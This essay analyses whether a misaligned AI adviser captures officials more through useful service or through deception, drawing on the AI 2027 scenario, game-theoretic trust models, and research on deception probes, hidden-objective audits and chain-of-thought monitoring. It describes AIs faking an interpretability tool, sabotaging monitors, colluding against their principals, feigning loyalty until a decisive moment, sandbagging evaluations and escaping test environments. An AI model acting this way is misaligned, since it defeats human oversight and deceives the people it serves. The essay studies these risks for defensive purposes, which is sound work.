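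This shows only what AI 2027 expects officials to do, not what real ones would do. In the scenario, though, people do accept some help from an AI they know is misaligned. OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but the company knowingly uses it for research because humans can read its reasoning well enough to catch any serious plotting. If officials knew that Agent-5 was misaligned, they might use it under close watch too, but they would be very unlikely to give it more autonomy.

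In a milder change, Agent-5 would stop deceiving people but still not tell them the truth. It wouldn't build a fake tool, sabotage the monitoring, or claim to be loyal. The committee might still give it more autonomy, because the committee already thinks things are probably fine and its monitors can't understand what Agent-5 is doing. Agent-5 could then win over the committee just by serving its wishes, relying on a false belief it had done nothing to create.

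But Agent-4 helped create that belief. After the October vote, weaker models flagged some of its lies, and humans asked it to explain its research. It pretended the work was too complicated for them and gave needlessly confusing explanations, because clear ones might have helped them align it. In the slowdown ending, researchers find that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read an AI's thoughts, and that humans can understand the method. An honest Agent-4 could therefore have given the committee a real version of the tool that Agent-5 later fakes.

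The ending probably depends more on this deception than on anything Agent-5 tells the President. It happens before Agent-5 has advised anyone, and the people it deceives are mainly OpenBrain's researchers. The officials are misled mostly because the experts they rely on can't tell them what the AI is thinking.

Agent-5's lies about the world matter much less. If it told officials the exact truth about Chinese weapons and gave them balanced briefings on every policy, they would still want to beat China and think Agent-5 could help. They might make a few decisions differently, but they would have no obvious reason to take back its authority.

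### The advisers in the slowdown ending

After shutting down Agent-4, OpenBrain builds a series of safer models. Safer-2 is the first that is aligned. By February 2028, Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and OpenBrain's CEO consults it on most of his decisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine 400,000 copies that think at 75 times human speed and have full reports ready for the hundred questions they most expect an official to ask.

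When the President and others ask Safer-3 for a strategy, it describes three options. America could hold back and let China overtake it. It could race for an overwhelming advantage, although China might respond with war, possibly nuclear. Or it could make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. According to the notes, a deal could also allow a slower pace and more peaceful uses of AI. Safer-3 also thinks more time could reduce the remaining risk of losing control of later systems.

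The President advised by Safer-3 chooses to race even though he has an honest adviser, a serious alternative and a warning that racing could lead to nuclear war. This suggests that the President in the race ending might also have rejected China's offer without any deception. But their choices aren't quite the same, because Safer-3 really is on the President's side and his main risk is war, while winning the race with Agent-5 would mean helping a hostile AI to win.

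Safer-4, which arrives in April 2028 and is far smarter than any human, gains much the same place in society as Agent-5. Both endings describe, in nearly identical words, AIs in government managing the economic transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. An AI in the story therefore doesn't need to deceive anyone to become this influential, as long as people think it is safe. They are right about Safer-4, but opinions are mixed on whether the models are aligned, and the AIs mostly wrote the safety case and the tests themselves.

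That summer, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray the country's people for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs agree on terms and design a decoy treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only the decoy story, so Chinese officials are deceived even though they, like the Americans, have very capable advisers.

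China's leaders didn't fully trust their AIs at first, but DeepCent-2 won them over by proving its worth and producing a great deal of convincing evidence that it was trustworthy. American diplomats warn them that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick, but agree to have older models run American-designed tests, which find nothing wrong. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 has sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has been in charge of security at China's datacentres.

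Kokotajlo and Lifland consider whether lie detectors could settle the matter. White House officials could swear that they were telling the truth, but China wouldn't trust an American lie detector, and DeepCent-2 might sabotage a Chinese one. Beijing can see that DeepCent-2 does good work as an adviser, but it has no reliable way to check whether DeepCent-2 is loyal. Washington is in the same position with its own AI adviser in the race ending.

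The comparison isn't controlled, because the two endings differ in other ways. In the slowdown ending, for example, members of the Oversight Committee can read each other's conversations with the AI. The same writers invented both endings, so the comparison can show only what they think matters. They seem to think that useful AIs will gain influence, aligned or not, and that humans lose control when they wrongly believe a misaligned AI is safe.

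### Did officials need much persuading?

Perhaps the race ending relies little on either route, because officials wanted to race from the start. In August the White House preferred a larger lead to a treaty, and in October the committee voted to continue with Agent-4. OpenBrain's leaders were then "all-too-easily convinced" that a few quick fixes had dealt with the risks. Agent-5 played no part in these decisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland also report that most of the people they have talked to at leading AI companies don't expect to slow down at all.

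This is a better explanation of why the race continues than of why Agent-5 ends up in charge. A government can race while keeping its AI under tight control, and the White House set up the committee partly to keep that control. Kokotajlo and Lifland think many people in the industry are arguably aiming for something like the race ending, but only because they expect the AIs to be aligned, a belief that turns out to be false in the story.

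The case for service comes mainly from a passage in *AI 2027* headed "Superpersuasion". In the story, Agent-5 wins officials over because its advice is better and faster, many important people already accept a reason to trust it, and officials have plenty of other things to worry about. The story doesn't rely on a superintelligent AI being able to talk anyone into anything, though Kokotajlo and Lifland think this might be possible. They point to a game in which one player acts as an AI and tries to persuade the other to let it out of a box. Some players who were sure they would refuse have given in.

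The claim that the story would work with the political skill of an ordinary lobbyist is plausible, but it covers only skills such as lobbying, strategy and charm. No ordinary lobbyist could build a fake mind-reading tool that passes every test. In the same passage, Agent-5 also produces evidence that it can be trusted, and does so at superhuman speed. The claim is therefore a good argument that winning over officials doesn't take a brilliant persuader, but it doesn't show that they would have made the same decisions if they had known the truth.

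Deception seems more necessary than serving officials' wishes, since it's hard to see any informed government giving Agent-5 control of its army. But deception can't explain why officials wanted to give Agent-5 more power in the first place. For that, Agent-5 also had to do useful work for them.

The race ending seems to need both routes, because each makes the other more effective. Agent-5's good work gives officials a reason to hand over power and makes them less inclined to check what it does. Its deception about its aims stops them from noticing that good work is poor evidence of loyalty. Agent-5 can then use its authority over small decisions to gain authority over large ones. It relies mainly on service in the economy, while deception matters more in the military and the treaty.

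### Persuasion or deference to competence

A similar disagreement came up on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), Cody Rushing argues that people are wrong to imagine AI persuasion as something like a salesman's pitch. He has run tabletop exercises, designed by the team behind *AI 2027*, in which players must estimate how persuasive very advanced AIs would be, and he thinks most of them guess too low. In his view, it will usually be in an official's interest to believe the AI, so the question is whether the official will notice the rare times it misleads him.

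He imagines a busy politician whose AI tries to make him distrust a longtime human adviser. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. His chief of staff, a think tank report and angry emails from voters all seem to support the AI's claim about the adviser, but all of this support traces back to the AI. When he asks for the case against the claim, the AI shows him the weakest arguments it can find.

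One commenter doubted that this would be so dangerous, because human technical advisers are often misaligned too, for instance when they exaggerate threats in their own field, and this hasn't destroyed any democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to be similar unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to them on a massive scale. The commenter also asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that a human couldn't.

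Rushing replied that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, because it would gain trust by "legibly succeeding" at many kinds of work and would control much of the information officials see. He thought bad human advisers had done limited damage because they couldn't influence many decision makers at once and the people they advised still did most of the important thinking. He had no particular catastrophic belief in mind beyond examples like getting an official to fire or distrust an adviser, but he thought many small decisions could add up to a catastrophe.

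The commenter then agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to systems between Agent-4 and Agent-5 in ability, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word. In the commenter's view, the problem was the temptation to defer to a very competent AI on every strategic question, and the solution was to build advisers that deserved that deference.

By the end, they disagreed mostly about what to call the problem. The commenter's description fits most of what Agent-5 does for officials, who follow its advice because it is usually right. But competence alone doesn't explain why Rushing's politician is persuaded, since he also has to believe a false claim and a report that the AI fabricated. The race ending also suggests an answer to the commenter's question about what an AI could convince people of that would be catastrophic. The most dangerous false belief in the story is that the AI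 adviser is safe. A human adviser whom officials wrongly trusted could do far less harm.

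## Which route is harder to detect

Suppose the Defense Secretary has used an AI adviser for a year and starts to wonder whether it is working against her. If it has lied to her about Chinese missiles, a satellite might show her the lie. If it has only given her good advice, she has no lie to find. This suggests that capture by service is harder to detect than capture by deception. The argument runs as follows:

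1. Deception leaves something false behind, such as a claim or a forged photograph, which someone can compare with the facts.
2. Service leaves nothing false behind, because the adviser really does what the official wanted.
3. While the adviser's aims and the official's aims call for the same advice, a loyal adviser and a disloyal one act alike.
4. So an official who sees only good service can't tell which kind of adviser she has.

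Premise 1 works best for deception about the world. Whether Chinese missiles exist doesn't depend on what the adviser says, so a second source can settle the matter. Officials have no second source on the adviser's loyalty, and Agent-5's fake interpretability tool passes every test that anyone can run. A misleading true statement also contains no false claim to check, although an official who knows that a report exists can learn something from the adviser's failure to show it.

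Premise 2 is right about the work, but the service is visible. Everyone in the race ending can see that officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and anyone with the records could count how seldom they overrule it. They can't tell from this whether Agent-5 has captured the officials or is just doing good staff work. A forged photograph may be hard to find, but once someone finds it, nobody needs to be persuaded that something is wrong.

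Premise 3 is the most open to doubt, because two sets of aims rarely match completely. An adviser that wants power has a reason to pick, among equally good plans, the one that gives it more access. Over hundreds of decisions, these choices might show up as a pattern. But the adviser could pass up these small gains for a while if it expected a much larger one later.

### Why an enemy gives good advice

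Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust a person whose motives she doesn't know. She can learn whether he is reliable only from what he does. An enemy does better to give honest advice until a decision is important enough to be worth losing her trust over, because if he misled her straight away, she would stop trusting him as soon as she saw the results. In Sobel's account, people become credible by giving accurate and valuable information or by providing useful services, so an enemy has a reason to do both.

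Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, adapt an example from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills a post in each of five periods. One candidate is dull and always gives the board a benefit of 0.5. The other is more able, and gives the board 1 if he follows its preferred policy and nothing if he follows his own. He is either loyal, meaning that he prefers the board's policy himself, or an opportunist. The board thinks he has a one in three chance of being loyal. If there were only one period, it would choose the dull candidate.

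With five periods, an opportunist has a reason to behave. He gets 3 from holding the post and following his own policy, 2 from holding it and following the board's, and 1 from following his own policy without the post. If he betrayed the board in the third period, he would get 3 in that period and 1 in each of the last two, because the board would never appoint him again. His total would be 5. If he behaved, he would get 2 in the third period and could expect 4 from the last two, for a total of 6.

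| Period | What an opportunist does | Board's estimate, beforehand, that he is loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows the board's policy | 1/3 |
| 2 | Follows the board's policy | 1/3 |
| 3 | Follows the board's policy | 1/3 |
| 4 | Betrays the board half the time | 1/3 |
| 5 | Always follows his own policy | 1/2 if he behaved in period 4, otherwise 0 |

The board sees three periods of perfect conduct and learns nothing from them, because an opportunist would have behaved just as well. (The game has other equilibria, but this one shows how the logic works.)

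The board has good reason to choose the able candidate, since over the five periods it can expect about 4.2 from him, compared with 2.5 from the dull one. Salonen and Wiberg say that the board should be happy not to know his type, because it would never appoint a known opportunist and would miss his good periods. This is true only because the worst he can do is waste a period. If his last act could destroy the organisation, three good periods would not make up for it.

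They also suggest that a well-paid post can keep effective but potentially revolutionary people quiet for a very long time without changing their ideology. An AI might stay quiet even longer. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits unusually long by human standards before it betrays anyone, because each further gain in power makes success more certain. Its record looks perfect until then. So does the record of Sobel's enemy, although that enemy is waiting for a big enough prize rather than a safe enough moment.

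Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in such models one side usually builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy may have secret information about a target. She leaves it unused at first so that she seems ignorant, and the target becomes less careful, until the information is too tempting not to use. An adviser that knew how to disable the system monitoring it could hide that ability in the same way, and the system would seem sound until the adviser needed to disable it.

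### What fifty good decisions show

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that her adviser is hostile. She then sees it handle 50 decisions without doing anything suspicious. If a hostile adviser would slip visibly 5% of the time, it would have only about an 8% chance of getting through 50 decisions without a slip. The chance that hers is hostile is now

(0.1 × 0.95^50) / (0.1 × 0.95^50 + 0.9) ≈ 0.8%

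But if a hostile adviser would never slip before the decisive moment, the 50 decisions tell her nothing and the chance is still 10%.

She probably doesn't know which of these assumptions is right. Suppose she thinks half of all hostile advisers are careless and the other half are patient. After fifty clean decisions, the chance that her adviser is hostile falls to 5.6%, and more clean decisions can't bring it below about 5.3%. The record is useful because it nearly rules out a careless enemy, but if her adviser is hostile, it is now about 93% likely to be patient.

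Honest mistakes make the record even less informative. For example, a loyal adviser might also give visibly bad advice 4% of the time, with nobody able to tell its mistakes from a hostile adviser's slips.

| Assumption about the adviser | Chance it is hostile after 50 clean decisions |
|---|---|
| A hostile one slips 5% of the time, a loyal one never | 0.8% |
| Half of hostile ones slip 5% of the time, the rest never | 5.6% |
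| A hostile one slips 5% of the time, a loyal one errs 4% of the time | 6.2% |
| A hostile one never slips before the decisive moment | 10% |

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a similar problem, in which a patient player makes promises and may be either honest or an opportunist. A kept promise is evidence of honesty when observers thought an opportunist would probably have broken it. The number of such occasions is limited, because each kept promise makes observers expect betrayal less. An official learns most about her adviser when it could have gained by betraying her, and an adviser that runs power plants well may rarely be in that position.

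The same arithmetic is the best support for premise 1. If the adviser in the third row of the table gives one piece of bad advice, the official's suspicion rises only from 10% to 12%, because loyal advisers make mistakes almost as often as hostile ones give bad advice. Now suppose she finds that it forged a photograph. If a hostile adviser would leave such evidence in 5% of decisions, and a loyal one would leave it by accident in 1 in 10,000, her suspicion should rise to 98%. An adviser that deceives people about the world risks leaving evidence of a kind that loyal advisers almost never leave.

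### Whether anyone can spot a lie

Officials often can't check the facts, so they may try to judge from an adviser's manner whether it is lying. People are bad at this. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from more than 24,000 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of true statements.

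If an official who is average at spotting lies thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being a lie, deciding that the speaker looks dishonest should raise her estimate only to about 12%, and deciding that he looks honest should lower it to about 9%. Most of these studies used human speakers, who might blush or hesitate, whereas a video avatar shows whatever expression its software gives it.

Researchers can look inside an AI, so Sobel's assumption that only actions reveal a person's motives might be false for machines. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tests a simple way of doing this. A linear probe is a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as it works and scores how much they resemble those of a model that is deceiving someone. The researchers trained probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested them on more realistic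 cases, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers, but the researchers still considered it too weak to serve as a robust defence.

A 1% error rate would also produce many false alarms for a heavily used adviser. Suppose it gives a million answers a day, ten of them deceptive. A probe of this quality would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only one flag in a thousand would be correct. The daily number of flags wouldn't help much in revealing the deception either, since false alarms would vary by about a hundred from day to day through chance alone. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the slowdown ending, the companies already have AI lie detectors but have been ignoring them because of the false alarms.

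Probes are more useful against deception than against service. When Agent-5 gives a minister a good plan for shortening hospital waiting lists, it isn't lying to him about the plan, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. To catch Agent-5, the probe would have to detect its ulterior motive for helping. OpenBrain's probes do pick up Agent-4's thoughts of takeover, but those alone prove little, because its alignment research requires it to think about the subject. An adviser that had decided to be useful for five years and then take over might also seldom need to think about the takeover during those years.

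### Looking for the aim itself

An audit for hidden objectives is meant to reveal what a model is trying to achieve, whether or not it has done anything wrong yet. In principle, this makes it much better than a lie detector for catching an adviser that is helpful but hostile.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to secretly aim for high scores from an automated grading system, including by doing things the system rewarded by mistake. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, didn't find it.

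This is encouraging, since three teams found the aim without waiting for a betrayal. But most officials are in the fourth team's position. They can question their adviser freely, but they have no access to its training data and wouldn't know how to use it, so they would have to rely on the company or on outside auditors. The researchers had also planted a single aim in a model much weaker than the best human experts, and the teams knew they were taking part in an exercise. In real life, a failed search would be much harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model had no hidden aim or that the auditors had missed it.

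OpenBrain's researchers run into the same difficulty in *AI 2027*. They deliberately create misaligned models to test whether their methods would catch one, and find fairly clear evidence that a scheming model could keep its aims throughout training without anyone noticing. This means that reassuring test results are weak evidence, but it doesn't show whether Agent-4 is scheming. Agent-4 also recognises most of the tests, which are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and behaves well in them.

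### How much of a model's reasoning people can read

Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Reading it is the most direct way to catch a serving adviser, as long as the text reflects the model's real reasons. If a model wrote that a power station would give it access to the grid and then recommended the station, a reader could learn its aim even though the recommendation was good.

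Developers' own reports suggest that monitoring a model's reasoning is getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

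These results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, so they are evidence that it can do so, not that it wants to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

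That last figure is hard to interpret on its own. The number of flags would halve if the model misbehaved half as often, but also if it misbehaved just as often and was caught half as often. OpenAI's other evaluations favour the first explanation, which may well be right. OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought.

Other companies may go further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that runs a model's internal layers repeatedly so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. The safety experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the technique becoming normal and leading to models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable, because even if OpenAI went no further,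 "others might". In Kokotajlo's scenario, Agent-4's internal language is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to humans.

If officials could no longer read an AI's reasoning, they would find it harder to detect an AI that wins them over by serving their wishes, but their ability to catch lies about the world would suffer much less. An official who can't read her AI adviser's reasoning can still check its claims about missiles by sending someone to count them. But if all the adviser's work is genuine, its reasoning may be the only evidence of whether it is loyal or waiting for a chance to pursue its own goals.

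### Whether finding the motive would expose both routes

Someone might object that neither route is harder to detect, because Agent-5 hides the same motive when it helps people and when it lies to them. On this view, investigators are looking for that motive in both cases, and if officials discovered it, they would distrust both Agent-5's reports and its good works.

This is mostly right about Agent-5, which serves officials while deceiving them about itself, so the useful contrast is between advisers that also lie about the world and those that don't. An audit could expose either kind, but the first gives investigators more to examine. They might never think to audit a trusted adviser until a photograph turned out to be false.

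A lie is also easier to show to a committee than a motive is. Ten people with no technical training can look at two photographs of the same missile base and see that they don't match. They can't judge a probe's reading for themselves, and when experts disagree about it, members who want to continue will find an expert who agrees with them. OpenBrain's researchers have some evidence about Agent-4's motive, but the committee still votes to continue.

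In other cases, the adviser's motives are known. The President knows that the technology executives who advise him have their own interests, but they could still capture him if he came to depend on their advice. Auditing their motives would only confirm what he already knew. He would learn more by checking how often he had overruled them and who had gained from his decisions.

An audit can also go out of date. Agent-4's goals shift gradually as OpenBrain continues to train it, and OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day. A company could audit a model thoroughly in May and correctly find no problem, but by September the minister could be relying on a model whose goals had changed. Its record of good service would continue uninterrupted.

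So the objection shows that a reliable way to find motives would be more useful than any amount of fact-checking, but it doesn't show that the two routes are equally hard to detect without one.

### Behaviour that might separate the two advisers

A loyal adviser should sometimes volunteer unwelcome options. Safer-3 does something close to this when it includes a deal with China among the President's options. But a hostile adviser can be frank too, since contradicting a president helps it look independent. An option is evidence of loyalty only if a hostile adviser would not want to raise it, whatever the official thinks of it. The official can recognise such options only if she has some idea of what a hostile adviser would want.

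One safe guess is that it would want to keep its power. An adviser that recommended limits on itself, such as having an outside company monitor it, would seem to give good evidence of loyalty. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows why this evidence may be weaker than it looks. In the model, a decision maker doesn't know whether her adviser shares her aims or is biased towards one decision. After each decision the truth comes out, and she revises her opinion of the adviser. Because a biased adviser recommends the decision it favours more often, recommending that decision always damages an adviser's reputation, even when the advice turns out to be correct, and recommending against it always helps. Morris mentions a Cold War analyst who thought the United States should improve relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism.

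Suppose half of all proposals to give an AI more autonomy are good ideas. A loyal adviser supports those and opposes the rest, while a hostile one supports them all. If an official initially sees a 10% chance that the adviser is hostile, that estimate should rise to 18% when the adviser supports a proposal and fall to zero when it opposes one. But a hostile adviser can make the same calculation and oppose half of the proposals too. Its advice would then reveal nothing about its loyalty, although the adviser would have to forgo some autonomy in the meantime.

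A loyal adviser might distort its advice too. It may oppose a useful expansion of its own role to avoid looking power-hungry, so that officials will listen to it about more important things later. In Morris's model, an honest adviser that cares enough about its reputation ends up giving advice that carries no information. But a biased adviser gives less biased advice while it has a reputation to protect, and the decision maker may learn something about whether her adviser is honest or biased. Which effect is largest depends on the model's parameters.

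If officials reward modesty with more trust, every adviser has a reason to seem modest. Officials would learn more if an adviser recommended a limit that would hinder a hostile adviser more than the extra trust would help it, such as a permanent off switch that it had no part in designing. If 80% of loyal advisers and 20% of hostile ones would recommend such a limit unasked, a recommendation would lower the estimated chance that an adviser is hostile from 10% to under 3%. This works only if the limit would actually constrain a hostile adviser. Agent-5 gives up little by letting OpenBrain keep its monitoring system, because Agent-5 largely designed the system and is trying to sabotage it.

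Officials could also ask the adviser to explain its work so that others can check it. A loyal adviser has good reason to be clear, whereas Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations. But according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, some of Agent-4's research is too difficult for humans, so the researchers can't tell from a bad explanation whether it is stalling. It might work better to ask about simpler parts of the work that an outside expert could explain well, and compare the adviser's answers with the expert's.

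Finally, officials could stage an opportunity for betrayal and see whether the adviser takes it. By Fudenberg and colleagues' reasoning, passing this test is good evidence of loyalty only if a hostile adviser would probably have failed it. A hostile adviser would pass if it recognised the test, or if it suspected one and could wait. But if it could never be sure which opportunities were real, it would have to let the real ones go too. The tests would then delay its betrayal without exposing it, for as long as officials could switch it off.

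## Which route is harder to resist

Resisting an adviser means refusing it more authority, or taking back what it has, once people have reason to suspect it. People can notice that something is wrong and still not resist. OpenBrain's researchers told the Oversight Committee that Agent-4 might be working against it, and the committee voted to keep using Agent-4 anyway.

Service is arguably harder to resist than deception. An official who discovers that his adviser lied has a reason to stop listening. If the adviser has served him well, he has only a suspicion, and acting on it means giving up real benefits that his rivals will keep.

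### Luddites and dinosaurs

Some officials in *AI 2027* refuse to use Agent-5. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that other people call those who refuse on principle luddites and those with more mundane reasons dinosaurs. Agent-5 never joins in and is always diplomatic and gracious. Both groups then lose out to rivals who use it.

Officials who refuse Agent-5's help can lose to rivals who accept it, even if they are right that it is dangerous. Suppose, for example, that two candidates are running for a Senate seat that is worth 100 to each of them. If both or neither use Agent-5, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one uses it, that candidate has an 80% chance. Both candidates also think Agent-5 is dangerous, and each expects to suffer harm worth 10 if one of them uses it and 20 if both do. The table shows what the first candidate can expect in each case.

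| | Her rival refuses the adviser | Her rival uses it |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses it | 50 | 10 |
| She uses it | 70 | 30 |

Each rival does better by using the adviser, whatever the other does. So both use it and get 30 each, although nobody has deceived them and they would have got 50 each if neither had used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual way out is a rule that binds both sides.

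Officials who already use Agent-5 would also feel its loss personally, as though they had lost a laptop and a best friend at once. A competing AI could make up for losing the laptop, but it couldn't replace the friend so easily.

Someone who wants to resist usually has to persuade colleagues too. In *AI 2027*, the few people who warn that Agent-5 is gathering power have only circumstantial evidence. The public remembers earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes that never came true, so people discount the new ones. Even suspicious people often mellow after long conversations with Agent-5 because it is so lovable and wise.

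### What a discovered lie changes

If the first candidate finds out that the adviser has been giving her false polling figures, she will probably drop it, because bad figures could lose her the election. A lie about the world often makes an adviser less useful to the person it lied to, so that person has a selfish reason to resist.

Suppose the candidate then finds out that the AI lied about its own aims. It still writes the best speeches in the state, and using it still raises her chance of winning by 30 percentage points. She would give it up only if she thought her own use of it would harm her more than those 30 points help her. A takeover could do her far more harm than that, but her decision alone may hardly change the chance of one.

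So an exposed lie about the adviser, though more alarming, may do less to change what each official does on her own. It is more likely to lead to action where one body can decide for everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down once it has proof of the lies, which it can do because it controls all the copies.

The victim of a lie may also want to hide it. A general who gave an AI control of his drones because of a forged photograph would have to explain why he believed it, so he has a reason to accept a milder explanation, such as a software fault, if someone offers one. And people sometimes keep following an adviser they know is biased, as many readers did in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment despite the warnings and labels.

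### Why it is easier to leave early

An official should give up her AI adviser if the expected harm from keeping it exceeds what she would lose by giving it up. Suppose a hostile adviser would do 1,000 units of harm, and a good one is worth 10 units a year more to her than her human staff. In the first year the staff are still there, so she would lose 10 units by giving up the adviser. By the fifth year, the people who knew how to run the payments system have retired, and replacing them would add 90 units to that loss.

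| When she considers leaving | Cost of leaving | Chance of hostility above which she should leave |
|---|---|---|
| First year, with staff in place | 10 | 1% |
| Fifth year, with staff gone | 100 | 10% |
| Fifth year, with some staff kept on standby | 30 | 3% |

If the official thinks there is a 5% chance that the adviser is hostile, she should leave in the first year but stay in the fifth, even though her evidence hasn't changed. Keeping some staff on standby would make leaving worthwhile again.

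The example assumes that the possible harm stays the same. If the adviser gained so much authority that the harm rose to 10,000 by the fifth year, she should leave at a 1% chance, just as in the first year. She might still stay, because the loss from leaving is certain and would come within weeks, whereas the harm is uncertain and might be years away.

### The case that deception is harder to resist

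A successful deception gives officials no reason to resist. When the fake interpretability tool shows Agent-5's thoughts as harmless, the Oversight Committee doesn't have to weigh its fears against its hopes of beating China. Strictly speaking, the committee has failed to notice the danger rather than failed to resist it, but this protects Agent-5 just as well.

Deception can also help an AI adviser after people become suspicious of it. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing doesn't expect AIs to convince people that 1+1=3, and doubts that they would need to. In Rushing's example, an AI turns a politician against his longtime human adviser. The politician may then lose the person who would have warned him about the AI or helped him manage without it.

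Officials who know what they are trading can protect themselves. A committee chairwoman who backs a bill in return for a bridge knows the terms and can refuse the next deal. A president who knows that his advisers from the technology industry have their own interests can get a second opinion or limit the length of their appointments. An official who wrongly thinks his adviser is loyal would see no need for these precautions.

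This is a strong argument, but it shows only that informed officials can set limits. They may not if each concession brings a new benefit, and the two candidates in the example knew everything and still used the adviser. Deception seems better at keeping resistance from starting, but once people have grounds for suspicion, service is often the greater obstacle because resisting would mean losing real benefits.

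### Flattery and attachment among ordinary users

Research on chatbots provides some evidence about how readily people give up an AI they like. Most of this research is about flattery rather than useful service.

Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone. The researchers also ran three experiments with about 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic responses left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again.

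If officials are like these participants, they won't drop a flatterer just because its advice is bad for them. But the experiments measured what people liked after brief contact, not whether they would give up an adviser they had come to suspect. They also don't show whether people would prefer a flatterer to an adviser that contradicts them and turns out to be right.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and praise bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that it had released the update because small trials suggested users liked it, even though some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

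This shows that a company can quickly withdraw a flattering system, even one that did well in trials. But it was an easy case, because the flattery was blatant enough for people to mock it in public, and OpenAI could go back to the previous version, which did the same work. A government that gave up Agent-5 would have nothing nearly as good to go back to.

The protests that August are closer to AI 2027's comparison with losing a laptop and a best friend. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and others complained that it had disrupted their work. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. In February 2026, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again despite more protests, saying that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

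Most people had apparently moved to newer models that did the same work as well or better, so usefulness alone may not keep people using one system when they have a good substitute. Affection seems to have lasted longer in a small group. That group could only complain to the company, whereas Cabinet members attached to Agent-5 would have a say in whether the government kept it.

### OpenAI's pauses and the President's brakes

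Events in 2026 are an imperfect test of what people do when a valuable AI system visibly misbehaves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo discussed the incident in an interview recorded later that month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argued that future AIs with longer-term goals would fail far more ambitiously.

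Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

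President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks, which supports the view that exposed misbehaviour makes people resist. But it resisted only particular models for limited periods, and began releasing another powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, between the two incidents. It also had more reason than most to fear a third incident, since people would blame it.

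Trump, by contrast, was deciding whether to slow down a whole industry. He had rejected the idea of AI guardrails earlier in September, and might have taken the same view even if no AI had ever done anything for him. Neither case involves an AI that won officials over by advising them, but the contrast still fits the argument about service. The company responsible for the misbehaviour stopped using certain systems, while a president concerned with the benefits of AI in general refused to slow down.

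### Machiavelli on ministers and flatterers

The problem of an adviser too useful to dismiss is much older than AI. In *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli advises rulers on choosing ministers (chapter 22) and avoiding flatterers (chapter 23).

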